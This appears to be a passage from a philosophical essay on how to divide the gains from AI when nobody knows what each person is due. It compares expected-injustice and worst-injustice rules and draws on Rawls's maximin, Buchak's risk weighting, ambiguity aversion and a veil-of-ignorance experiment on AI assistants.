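Counting surpluses in this way also has strange results in larger groups. With four people, one of whom is due everything, equal shares leave one person three quarters short and three people a quarter over. The square roots of these amounts add up to 2.37, but the total never exceeds 2 if one person gets everything. Rabinowicz's minimax then rejects equal shares too, mainly because three people have slightly too much. The worst-injustice rule still recommends equal shares, since they leave nobody more than three quarters short.

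If a divider counts only the square roots of shortfalls, the two rules disagree however many people there are. With four people, equal shares have an injustice of 0.87 whoever is due everything, while giving everything to one person has an injustice of 0.75 on average and 1 at worst. Minimising the worst injustice therefore recommends equal shares, but minimising the expected injustice recommends giving everything to one person. So Rabinowicz's doubt seems justified for cash but not for services that people need in full.

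### Scholarships and lotteries

When goods can't be divided, equal treatment may be a bad choice under both rules. In Rabinowicz's scholarship example, nobody knows which of two deserving candidates should get the better of two scholarships, and the only way to treat them equally is to withhold both scholarships. Suppose that giving the better scholarship to the wrong person has an injustice of 1 and withholding both has a certain injustice of 3. Giving the better scholarship to either candidate then has an expected injustice of 0.5 and a worst injustice of 1, both lower than 3. Both rules recommend against withholding whenever it is more unjust than giving the better scholarship to the wrong person.

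The short proof fails here because no available option is the average of the two assignments. If the divider could pool the money and pay each candidate half, equal shares would again be among the best options under any convex measure. Most AI gains, such as stock, cash and computing time, can be split this way, though a seat on a company's board can't.

The obvious way to award the scholarships is to toss a coin. Rabinowicz agrees, because a coin toss avoids arbitrary favouritism, but he denies that it is as good as equal treatment when equal treatment is available. The outcome is still unequal, and inequality in outcomes may matter for fairness. Under both rules, choosing at random between reshufflings of a division is only as good as picking one outright, because all of them have the same expected and worst-case injustice.

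Anyone who prefers the coin toss therefore has to value something besides outcomes. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that a lottery is fair because, when people's equal claims can't all be met, it gives them equal chances instead. It also keeps out unjust influences, such as wealth in an auction. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, denies that chances can be fair or unfair in themselves.

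This dispute matters in the case where one of three people is due everything. If only expected summed shortfalls and equal chances mattered, a lottery for all the gains from AI would be as good as an equal split. Few people would accept that, and the worst-injustice rule explains why they might object. The lottery could leave the person who is due everything with nothing, while an equal split guarantees them a third.

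### Other grounds for presuming equality

In *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, Gosepath bases the presumption of equality on a duty to justify. Justice requires people to give everyone's claims equal consideration, and a division is justified only if free and equal people could all agree to it for good reasons. Anyone who gets less under an unequal division can ask why, and if there is no relevant difference between people, nobody can give a good reason. In that case, only equal shares can be justified.

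Gosepath's argument doesn't involve measuring injustice, so it applies whether or not injustice grows faster than the shortfall. He also rejects the alternatives that owners of AI companies might propose. Leaving goods with their present holders is a division like any other, and those who have less may ask for a justification. A lottery doesn't justify the loser's share either, unless the participants agreed to it. Gosepath allows, however, that a lottery may be the best procedure for goods that can't be divided.

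Katzner instead based the presumption on whether it is worse to treat equals unequally or unequals equally. Courts presume innocence partly because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and Katzner's presumption would need a similar difference between the two mistakes. Some legal scholars think there is one. Räikkä cites Kent Greenawalt's claim that people resent getting less than their equals more than they resent getting the same as less deserving people. Räikkä replies that people's reactions don't show which treatment is more just.

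Rabinowicz doesn't need to assume that treating equals unequally is worse than treating unequals equally. Suppose two people have a 10% chance of being due 50 units each, a 45% chance of being due 80 and 20, and a 45% chance of being due 20 and 80. Dividing 80/20 between equals leaves one person 30 units short, and so does dividing equally when 80/20 or 20/80 is fair. But a divider who chooses 80/20 may also give the larger share to the wrong person, which leaves the other 60 units short. The expected shortfall is therefore 30 units for the unequal division and 27 for equal shares, even though there is a 90% chance that the two people are due different amounts.

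This also answers an old objection from the philosopher Richard Norman, which Räikkä discusses. Norman argued that if there is no reason for any particular division, equal shares are as arbitrary as any other division. Räikkä compares the divider to a walker who doesn't know whether an old bridge will hold and takes another path. The walker has no evidence that the bridge is weak, but has a good reason to avoid the worst outcome.

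Stark (2018), in *The Presumption of Equality*, raises a different problem. If a principle such as the equal worth of persons implies equal shares, no departure from them can be just. If it doesn't, other divisions, such as giving each person what they deserve, may also satisfy it, and equality has no special status. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that equal shares are just unless there is a reason to depart from them. Rabinowicz doesn't think this, since he allows that equal shares may be certain to be unjust. He recommends them only given particular information, and his recommendation can change with that information. Räikkä (2019), in *On the presumption of equality*, likewise warns against confusing the presumption with the claim that all people are relevantly alike unless there is a specific reason to treat them differently.

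The outcome-based defence stops protecting equal shares once the evidence favours someone. Gosepath's defence still protects them, because anyone who wants more than an equal share must justify this to everyone else. Räikkä tests that requirement with a case in which two builders, A and B, are to share two paintings. The evidence gives an 85% chance that A deserves both, a 10% chance that they deserve one each and a 5% chance that B deserves both.

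| Division | Expected shortfall, in paintings | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 0.2 | 2 |
| One each | 0.9 | 1 |

Räikkä thinks it reasonable to give A both paintings, and calls it extremism to insist on equal shares when they are very likely to be unjust. The worst-injustice rule still requires equal shares, because either builder might be due both paintings. It recommends the same division whether the probabilities are 85/10/5 or completely unknown.

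### What the divider of AI gains knows

Ignorance about who is due what from AI is far from symmetric. The divider knows that engineers at an AI company contributed more directly than fishers on a remote island, and that some families have no clean water. If contribution or need might be the right standard, such facts change how likely each distribution is to be just. No serious view of need gives an engineer more than a hungry child, so swapping their shares in a plausible distribution makes it implausible.

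Most people's contributions are much less clear than the engineers'. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the difficulty of measuring contributions amounts to a presumption of equality among people whose contributions nobody can tell apart. It can't show that the engineers should get the same as everyone else, because the engineers' contribution is known to be larger.

Opposing moral views can also create a kind of symmetry between people whose circumstances are well known. Suppose the need view gave Ada, Ben and Chloe 10/20/70 instead of 10/30/60, mirroring the contribution view's 70/20/10. If the two views are equally likely, swapping Ada and Chloe leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even though Ada built the system and Chloe is poor. The worst-injustice rule then gives 45.6/8.9/45.6, and averaging the views gives 37.8/24.4/37.8. Both rules give Ada and Chloe equal shares, but averaging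 gives Ben much more.

Under the expected-injustice rule, a small change in the probabilities can make the shares unequal. If the contribution view has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each, averaging gives Ada 41 units and Chloe 35. The worst-injustice rule still gives them 45.6 units each, because it gives equal shares whenever their highest due shares match.

Räikkä describes a similar case in which two workers are to share two paintings. The only possible standards are need, which gives them one each, and diligence, which gives both to the first worker. The presumption of equality then has no force, because either mistake would give one painting to the wrong person. Equal shares become the safe choice only if another possible standard, such as effort, would give both paintings to the second worker. By the same reasoning, disagreement about fairness doesn't support equal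 shares between an engineer and a shareholder if every plausible view gives the engineer at least as much.

People can also create ignorance on purpose. The person who divides the paintings in Räikkä's example is not to blame for her lack of information, but an AI company that reveals only how much text it used makes it harder to tell writers from everyone else. A divider who can't get the records may still do best to choose equal shares, but the company shouldn't be able to cite its own secrecy as a reason to pay the writers no more than others.

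### Equal shares within groups

Rabinowicz also considers a divider who can tell a group's members from outsiders but not from one another. He asks whether every division has an alternative that treats the members equally without increasing expected injustice. For divisible goods, he suggests pooling the members' shares and dividing them equally within the group, leaving everyone else's shares unchanged.

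If the divider's information doesn't distinguish the members of a group, giving them equal shares of the group's total does at least as well under both rules as any other split, for any impartial, convex measure of injustice. Reshuffling shares within the group changes neither the expected injustice nor the worst case, because the information doesn't distinguish the members. Averaging over all the reshufflings gives each member the same amount and leaves everyone else's share unchanged. Because the measure is convex, this average does at least as well as the original division under both rules.

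This greatly simplifies the problem of sharing AI gains among eight billion people, because the divider needs to decide only how much each group gets. Suppose AI yields $80 trillion a year, two billion people are poor and six billion are not, and the divider knows nothing else about anyone. On one view, everyone is due $10,000. On another, equally likely view, each poor person is due $25,000 and everyone else $5,000.

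| Division | Each poor person | Everyone else | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-injustice rule | $21,250 | $6,250 | $3,750 |
| Average of the two views | $17,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

Both rules recommend equal shares within each group and differ only in how much to transfer between the groups. The difference is large, at $3,750 a year for each poor person.

The groups should reflect what the divider knows about people. If some of the poor have expensive illnesses and the divider knows who they are, they form their own group. If the divider knows only that such people exist, then on the need view equal shares among the poor will give the sick too little, and it may be worth paying to find out who they are. With better information, the divider will therefore tend to split large groups whose members get equal shares into smaller groups that get different shares.

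At the extreme, a group has only one member, like the founder to whom the worst-injustice rule gave $40 trillion. Suppose instead that the divider is certain somebody is due $40 trillion but has no idea which of the eight billion people it is. Everyone's highest due share is then $40 trillion, so the worst-injustice rule gives each person $10,000. The expected-injustice rule also allows equal shares, under any impartial and convex measure. The founder's fortune under the worst-injustice rule therefore depends on the divider knowing who the founder is.

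## Whether Rawls's case for maximin carries over to injustice

The best-known argument for attending to the worst case also begins with people who don't know who is who. In what Rawls called the original position, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents, aims and psychological make-up. They can't tailor the principles to their own advantage because they don't know what would benefit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice, and Rawls expected them to choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle, which, in the wording quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, permits only inequalities "to the greatest benefit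 of the least advantaged".

Rawls argued that the parties would reach these principles by maximin, choosing the option whose worst result is best. The worst-injustice rule applies maximin to injustice. If maximin is right for people who don't know their place in society, it may also seem right for a divider who doesn't know what anyone is due.

### Three conditions for maximin

Rawls didn't think it rational to use maximin in general, as lecture notes from Pomona College point out. He defended it only for unusual circumstances. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, lists his three conditions:

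- The parties can't assign probabilities to the possible results.
- They care little about what they might gain above the level that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could turn out far worse than that level.

Suppose one constitution guarantees everyone a decent life, while another would make most people slightly richer but might enslave the rest, whose number is unknown. All three of Rawls's conditions hold here, and few people would gamble on the second constitution. The case for maximin is much weaker if the chance of slavery is known to be one in a trillion, if the guaranteed life is miserable, or if the worst that can happen is having a slightly smaller house.

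### The poorest group and the worst outcome

Economists use the word "maximin" both for the difference principle, which concerns how well the least advantaged group lives, and for the rule of choice when the outcome is unknown. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that these are "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. The difference principle applies even when everybody knows who belongs to the least advantaged group.

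Buchak reports that one of Rawls's independent reasons is that utilitarianism is too demanding on the poor, who may have to accept less so that people who already have more can gain even more. Under the difference principle, the demands fall on the fortunate instead, who can bear them more easily. This reason counts against the worst-injustice rule in the founder case, where eight billion people give up half their income for one person's possible claim.

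There is also a problem with using the original position at all, because its parties choose the principles that settle what people are due, and so have no due shares to fall short of while they are choosing. The divider's problem is that nobody knows which principles are correct. If Rawls's argument succeeds, it supports one row of the table. With a fixed total, that row is equal shares, since any other division would leave somebody with less than an equal share. The argument doesn't tell the divider how to weigh this row against the others.

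A defender of the worst-injustice rule therefore can't simply borrow Rawls's conclusion, but can try to show that the three conditions hold for injustice too, since they are about rational choice in general.

### Missing probabilities

The divider lacks well-grounded probabilities for contribution, need and equality. Rawls's parties also lack probabilities, but because Rawls deliberately withholds the information. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains that Rawls withholds more than impartiality requires because he wanted principles that hold for people simply as moral persons, whatever their society happens to be like.

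Nobody has a similar reason to hide evidence about which view of fairness is correct. A divider who can't say whether the need view has a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 may still have good reason to think it far more likely than the view that gives a founder half the world's gains. Some decision rules can use such partial knowledge, so the divider doesn't have to ignore it for lack of precise probabilities.

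### Shortfalls below the ceiling

The worst-injustice rule caps shortfalls at 21.1 units for Ada, Ben and Chloe. Rawls's second condition would hold only if it mattered little whether people ended up 21 units short, 10 units short or not short at all.

The condition is plausible for wealth, because a person who already has enough to live well may not care much about having more. It is less plausible for injustice. Someone who is 21 units short has not been treated justly enough, and making up ten of those units provides about half of what they are still owed. Squaring the shortfalls does little to make the condition more plausible, because although the last few missing units become almost negligible, a unit just below the ceiling still counts nearly as much as one just above it. Anyone who thinks that reductions below the ceiling hardly matter must also be fairly indifferent to Ben's certain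 loss of at least 7.8 units.

Reductions below the ceiling would matter little if the ceiling itself were trivial. Suppose the highest due shares of three people add up to 103, so that the rule leaves nobody more than one unit short. Under any alternative that gives nobody more than their highest due share, the three people's largest possible shortfalls add up to three units. No one can then be more than three units short, so these alternatives are safe too, and Rawls's third condition fails.

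With eight billion people, the worst-injustice rule can keep every possible injustice trivial where another division would risk a large injustice to one person. Suppose that on one view everyone is due $10,000, while on another an inventor is due an extra $8 billion and everyone else a dollar less. The rule pays the inventor almost all of the $8 billion, and everyone else gets $9,999. Hardly anyone would mind losing the dollar, while equal shares might leave the inventor $8 billion short. This kind of case is the most favourable to the rule, but even here Rawls's argument carries over only if such a shortfall is intolerable.

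### What would be intolerable

Rawls wanted the parties to avoid unacceptably low levels of liberty or material wealth. People have reason to avoid slavery and destitution whatever else they want from life, so parties who know nothing about their own aims can still agree to rule out both.

An inventor with $10,000 lives as well as everyone else. If the contribution view is right, the inventor has still suffered a serious injustice, and a follower of Nozick may call it intolerable however comfortable the inventor is. But only people who already accept a strong claim from contribution or property would agree, and the divider can't rely on their judgement while unsure whether such claims exist.

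Whether a small share of a huge gain is intolerable therefore depends on how much the share buys and what else the person has. An extra $5,000 a year is welcome to someone with a good job, but it may be too little to live on for someone in an expensive city whose job no longer exists. If AI comes to do every essential task and wages dwindle, many people may have nothing except their share.

The worst-injustice rule doesn't protect such people. It gave Ben nothing even though he was certainly due 20 units and only the other 80 were in dispute. If he needs his 20 units to survive, following the rule means letting him die to make Ada's and Chloe's possible shortfalls smaller. Someone who finds Rawls's third condition compelling should reject this division.

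### A guaranteed floor

The third condition does support a floor, meaning a minimum that everyone gets whichever view of fairness is correct. The divider can share out the rest by another rule. Suppose the contribution view has a probability of 0.7, the need and equality views have 0.15 each, and nobody can live on less than 20 units.

| Division | Average total shortfall | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
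| Lowest expected injustice, no floor: 70/20/10 | 14.5 | 10 |
| Lowest expected injustice with a floor of 20: 60/20/20 | 18.5 | 20 |
| Worst-injustice rule: 48.9/12.2/38.9 | 29.2 | 12.2 |

Under the floor, Ada loses ten units that are probably hers, but Chloe has enough to live on. The worst-injustice rule is worse than the floor for both of them, although the largest shortfall any individual could suffer is smaller under it.

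A worldwide floor of $3,000 per person a year would cost $24 trillion, or 30% of gains of $80 trillion. The third condition doesn't help decide how to divide the remaining $56 trillion. Rawls faced a similar situation when he considered a "mixed conception" that keeps the equal liberties but replaces the difference principle with some other way of dividing wealth. Buchak notes that he relied mainly on the second condition to argue against it, but that condition usually fails for injustice.

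Buchak also describes a more general version of Rawls's approach. It sorts people into those who lack basic liberties, those who have liberties but can't meet their basic needs, and those with more than enough. Only the lowest group that has anyone in it counts. This gives absolute priority to people below the floor, which would be hard to accept if lifting one person over it used up most of the gains, but is easier to defend when providing the floor uses 30% of the gains.

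People will disagree about the level of the floor, and no level is neutral between views. If Ada rightfully owns all 100 units, any floor takes something that belongs to her. The case for a floor is that it limits the harm to people who could lose everything, while those who give up part of their share usually remain well off.

### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his best-known example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts tomorrow, so you would have to take a flight that has a tiny chance of crashing. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death, so maximin requires you to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

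Rawls can reply that his conditions don't hold here, because you know roughly how safe flying is and you care a great deal about the better job. The example is more damaging to the worst-injustice rule, which has no such conditions and gives the founder $40 trillion however unlikely the founder's claim is to be right.

Harsanyi also thought that the original position, with a better rule of choice, supports utilitarianism. Suppose each party assumes an equal chance of turning out to be any of the n people in society, and all agree on how well off each person would be. Let uᵢ be person i's level of wellbeing. A party who maximises expected utility then chooses the society with the highest

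(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ,

which is simply average utility.

A similar argument supports the expected-injustice rule. If a party is equally likely to be Ada, Ben or Chloe, and each view of fairness is equally likely, the party's expected shortfall is a third of the total shortfall averaged across those views. The party's expected shortfall is 7.0 units under equal shares and 9.9 under the worst-injustice rule's division. A party who cares only about the expected size of their own shortfall should therefore choose equal shares.

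This argument needs two sets of probabilities, though, and they have different justifications. The equal chance of being each person is an assumption rather than a prediction. Buchak, who adopts it from Harsanyi, regards it as a way of treating everyone equally. Moral views have no right to equal treatment, so the divider still has to find evidence for how likely each view is to be correct.

Harsanyi also complained that the difference principle is unfair to the legitimate needs of more fortunate people. The worst-injustice rule doesn't have this fault, because it counts a rich person's possible claim in full. In the founder case, it is instead unfair to less fortunate people.

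### Extra weight for worse outcomes

Buchak defends a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, in which every outcome counts but worse ones count for more. In her example, policy X leaves 20% of people at a utility of 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, while policy Y puts everybody at 4. Average utility is 4.01 under X and 4 under Y, so Harsanyi would choose X. Under maximin, Y is better because the worst-off have a utility of 4 rather than 1.

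Buchak's method starts from the lowest level and adds each further gain, weighted by a function r of the proportion of people who get at least that gain. With r(p) = p², policy X comes to

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10.

Policy Y is still worth 4, so it ranks first. Unlike maximin, Buchak's method allows a loss for the worst-off if others gain enough. A third policy that left 1% of people at 3 and put everyone else at 10 would be worth 9.86, so it would rank above Y.

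This caution comes from how people take risks for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but help a pulled muscle a little. You might reasonably try heat on your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should use ice on his unless you know that he would take the risk. When we don't know people's attitudes to risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This rules out maximin, since it isn't reasonable to be so cautious that you never leave home for fear of a car accident.

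A divider who takes moral risks on behalf of billions of people could use the same weights for views of fairness. With three equally likely views and r(p) = p², the view on which a division does worst gets a weight of 5/9, the next 3/9 and the best 1/9.

| Division | Total shortfall, plain average | Total shortfall, Buchak's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 21.1 | 29.3 |
| 40/25/35 | 22.8 | 27.6 |
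| Worst-injustice rule: 48.9/12.2/38.9 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

The compromise now beats equal shares, because it does less badly if the contribution view is right. The weights also limit the influence of improbable views. A bad result with a small probability q gets a weight of 1 − (1 − q)², which is at most 2q, so a view with a one-in-a-million chance of being right counts as if its chance were about two in a million. If the divider adds up shortfalls, the founder gets $10,000 like everyone else.

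Weithman objects to the equal-chance assumption. To work out their chances, Buchak's parties must know how many people would end up in each social class under each principle. That depends on wages, how people value leisure and even how envious they are, so Weithman doubts that anyone could know it. Buchak had anticipated this kind of objection in a 2023 article, arguing that knowing, for example, that a system puts 60% of people in the upper class wouldn't bias anybody. Weithman answers that impartiality isn't enough. Class sizes depend on a society's technology, culture and markets, which may themselves be unjust, and principles that take these as given can't be used to criticise them.

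Weithman limits this objection to principles for a society's basic institutions, and leaves open whether Buchak's method suits narrower questions such as how to divide scarce medical resources. Questions about sharing AI gains can be of either kind. A company deciding who benefits from a fund can take the numbers of rich and poor people as given. But a law about who may own AI would help determine those numbers, so Weithman's objection applies to such a law.

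### From small shortfalls to large ones

Views that give worse-off people some but not absolute priority face another problem. *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson, 2022) shows that modest judgements about small inequalities can imply extreme judgements about large ones.

Suppose that, at every level of wellbeing w, you would rather have Ann and Bob both at w than have Ann half a unit lower and Bob one unit higher. Suppose also that the moral value of wellbeing depends only on each person's own level and that further units never become more valuable. The unit above w must then be worth less than the half-unit just below it, which is worth at most half of the full unit below w. Each further unit is therefore worth less than half the one before, so even infinitely many units above w are worth less than the single unit just below it. If Ann and Bob were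 both at w, you would have to reject any gain for Bob, however large, if it meant Ann losing one unit.

A milder judgement leads to the same problem. If you would reject, at every level, a gain of 1 when someone else loses 0.9, you must reject any gain, however large, when someone else loses 8. The problem remains even if the judgement applies only to people who aren't very well off. If you would reject a gain of 1 for a loss of 0.75 among people at levels up to 100, you must prefer everyone at 75 to half the people at 55 and half at 1.67 million.

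Buchak's kind of view escapes this argument because its weights depend on people's rank, so Nebel and Stefánsson construct another argument against it. In a population of 10,000, suppose that for any two neighbours in the ranking, you would reject a change that gives the better-off person 1 unit but makes the worse-off person lose 0.9. Each person's weight is then at most nine tenths of the weight of the person just below them. This commits you to preferring equality to a change in which half the people lose 2 units each and the other half gain 10²²⁹ units each.

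The first argument also applies to injustice measures that add up a penalty for each person's shortfall. Suppose that, for every s, you would rather leave two people s units short than leave one s + 0.9 short and the other s − 1 short. If the penalty grows at a constant or increasing rate as the shortfall rises, each further missing unit must be at least 11% worse than the one before. The hundred-and-first missing unit is then more than 37,000 times as bad as the first. A mild preference for spreading small losses evenly therefore leads to a measure close to the worst-injustice rule. Adding up squared shortfalls avoids this result only because it doesn't support that preference once s is above about 9.

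Measuring losses in wellbeing instead of money doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a divider dislikes unequal wealth only because money is worth less to richer people. Suppose also that when two people have the same wealth, up to $100,000 each, the divider would refuse to take $500 from one to give the other $1,000. The divider must then prefer two people with $75,000 each to one with $67,000 and one with $17 trillion.

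Nebel and Stefánsson see three options: look for a different theory, accept the extreme conclusions, or stop objecting to the small inequalities. They hope for a better theory but are pessimistic about finding one, and they think their results give utilitarianism some indirect support. For the divider, the easiest judgement to give up is the one about small shortfalls. The preference for two people each being 50 units short, rather than one being 50.9 short and the other 49, is weak, and hardly anyone would insist on it if it meant paying the founder trillions.

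### Choosing for an AI behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some fields had many trees and others few, and participants got their fields at random.

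Participants chose whether their group's AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose behind the veil, before they knew their own field, and others chose afterwards. The odds ratios below compare the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil with the odds for people who knew their field.

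| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: basic game | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2: larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3: real-time game with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4: participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5: charts only, without descriptions of the principles | 196 | no significant effect |

The larger studies give more precise estimates, so the veil probably a little more than doubles the odds. In *How can we build human values into AI*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) write that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game. But in the fifth, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between people behind the veil and people who knew their field. A principle's wording seems to matter as well as what it does.

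Participants then said what they would choose in another round, this time knowing their new field. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil did so again even though it would now cost them money, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their field. Of those who had first chosen the largest harvest and would now lose by it, 29% repeated their choice if they had made it behind the veil and 33% if they had not.

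Whether people chose out of caution or out of fairness matters for Rawls's argument. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This is some evidence that the veil does more than make people protect themselves. But participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the result, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. The fourth study also raises doubts about the fairness explanation, because the veil still had an effect when there was no other human to be fair to.

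The participants in the research by Weidinger and colleagues came from one country and played for a bonus of at most £1.50. Even a perfect experiment couldn't show what justice requires. The researchers say that such evidence can inform the debate but not settle it. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call the research a proof of concept and say that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate procedures.

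The choice in the game also differs from the divider's. The assistant helped the players with the poorest fields, who were the worst-off but not necessarily the most wronged. Because chance assigned the fields, nobody had earned a good one, and the game gave participants little reason to think about what contributors are due. Participants in the AI studies also had only two principles to choose from, and neither combined a guaranteed floor with a high total. People behind a veil supported principles of that kind in earlier laboratory experiments on income division by Norman Frohlich and colleagues. The choices in the AI studies therefore don't show that participants would rather help the worst-off as much as possible than guarantee everyone enough.

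## What to do when the probabilities are poorly grounded

The example with a guaranteed floor used a probability of 0.7 for the contribution view, and earlier examples used a third for each view. Someone who preferred 0.4 for the contribution view would be hard to refute, because nobody can count how often contribution turns out to be the right standard, and philosophers who know the same arguments disagree. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not support one precise probability for each possibility. A coin toss is uncertain but not ambiguous, because we know that each side has a chance of a half.

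### Ellsberg's two urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard illustration. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown ratio. You bet on a colour, draw one ball and win $100 if it matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on. But Ellsberg found that a majority would rather draw from the urn with the known ratio, whichever colour they bet on.

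No probabilities can justify both preferences. If red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, black has more than an even chance, so a bet on black should be more attractive from that urn. Yet *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley 2022) reports that many experiments have found people with both preferences, a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion.

It isn't obviously a mistake to choose an option with a slightly lower estimated chance of success because the evidence for that estimate is stronger. Bradley imagines a doctor choosing between a treatment that works 85% of the time, according to extensive evidence, and a new one that worked in 88% of cases in a far smaller set of trials. The doctor could reasonably prescribe the older treatment, because the new treatment's trials may be a poor guide to this particular patient.

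Ellsberg also warns against inferring equal probabilities from indifference. A person who doesn't mind whether they bet on red or black from the unknown urn may think the colours equally likely, or may have noticed only that the worst result is $0 either way. Similarly, a divider who can't choose between contribution, need and equality doesn't necessarily believe that each has a probability of one third.

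The comparison with urns is imperfect because the unknown urn contains a definite number of red balls, and no such hidden number exists for the need view.

### Why a third each is not neutral

According to the indifference principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them all the same probability. The probabilities then depend on how the divider lists the possibilities, so the principle is less neutral than it sounds.

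Suppose a philosopher splits need into lack of income and lack of health, and both versions give Ada, Ben and Chloe 10/30/60. The table now has four rows, so if each row is equally probable, the probability of need rises from a third to a half. If the divider averages the views, the best division changes from 37.8/27.8/34.4 to 30.8/28.3/40.8. Chloe gains more than six units, although nobody has learned anything about what she is due. A third version of need with the same division, such as lack of schooling, would raise the probability of need to 0.6. A divider who adds up shortfalls would then choose 10/30/60, whereas equal shares were among the best divisions with the original three rows.

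A defender of the principle could give equal probabilities to families of views and then divide each family's probability evenly among its members. But there are several ways to form the families. Need and equality both ignore what people have done, so they could form one family and contribution the other, which would give contribution a probability of a half. Contribution and need both call for unequal shares, so they could equally well form one family and equality the other, which would give contribution a quarter.

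The problem comes from the indifference principle, not from averaging. If the divider had a good reason to assign need a probability of one third, they could split that third among the different versions of need without changing the best division.

Splitting doesn't affect the worst-injustice rule, because the rule uses only each person's largest due share. But adding a new candidate can change the division, as the row that gave Ada all 100 units showed. If one version of need made Chloe due 70 units, the division would change from 48.9/12.2/38.9 to 45.6/8.9/45.6, however far-fetched that version was. Someone who wanted more for Chloe would therefore split need into more versions if the divider relied on the indifference principle, but propose a more extreme version of it if the divider followed the worst-injustice rule.

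### The cautious expected-injustice rule

The divider could accept that different lists of the views give different probabilities, rather than choosing one list. Suppose each version of a view on the list gets equal probability. If contribution comes in three versions (by hours, by cost and by value added) and need and equality in one each, contribution gets a probability of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each. If need and equality come in two versions each and contribution in one, contribution gets 0.2 and the others get 0.4 each. If the divider finds nothing in the arguments that narrows this range, the contribution view has a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and need and equality share the rest evenly.

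The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give a rule for such cases. It values each option at the lowest expected utility that any probability distribution in a given set would assign to it. For injustice, the worst value is the highest, so the cautious expected-injustice rule is to choose the shares that

minimise max Σₖ pₖ d(x, yᵏ), with every xᵢ at least zero and Σ xᵢ = T,

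where the maximum is over all the probability distributions that the evidence allows. If it allows only one, this is the ordinary expected-injustice rule. If it allows all of them, the divider minimises the largest injustice on any view, whatever the measure d.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from conditions on a person's preferences. To express caution, they require a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Betting on red from the unknown urn is as good as betting on black, but staking half the prize on each colour guarantees $50. A cautious person values this guarantee because it doesn't depend on the unknown ratio. Under ordinary expected utility, a person who cares only about the average amount of money would be indifferent between the mixture and either bet.

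The table compares equal shares, the worst-injustice rule's division, the contribution view's recommended shares and a fourth division, 45.8/25/29.2. We measure injustice by the sum of the shortfalls. Expected injustice rises or falls steadily as the contribution view's probability changes, so we need to check only the two ends of the range.

| Division | Expected total shortfall if contribution has a probability of 0.2 | The same at 0.6 | Largest total shortfall on any view |
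|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 18.0 | 27.3 | 36.7 |
| Worst-injustice rule: 48.9/12.2/38.9 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| Contribution: 70/20/10 | 38.7 | 19.3 | 60 |
| 45.8/25/29.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 35.8 |

A divider who was sure the probability was exactly 0.6 should choose the contribution shares. But if 0.2 is just as defensible, the expected injustice of these shares could be 38.7, compared with at most 27.3 for equal shares and 29.8 for the worst-injustice rule's division. The cautious rule therefore ranks equal shares first among these three.

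The fourth division does better still, and no division has a lower maximum. Its expected total shortfall is 24.2 whatever the contribution view's probability is, so the divider is as well protected against overrating the view as against underrating it. (Ada has to get 45.8 units for this. Ben can get anything from 20.8 to 30, with the remainder going to Chloe.)

The exact limits of the range matter little, even if 0.2 and 0.6 are as arbitrary as any single number. The same division is best for any range that extends to both sides of a half, such as 0.4 to 0.7 or zero to one, as long as the rest is still split evenly between need and equality. Ada gets 36.7 units if the whole range lies between a third and a half, and 70 if it lies above a half. The jump between 0.49 and 0.51 therefore becomes two smaller jumps, with a compromise in between for a divider who can't tell whether the probability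 is above or below a half.

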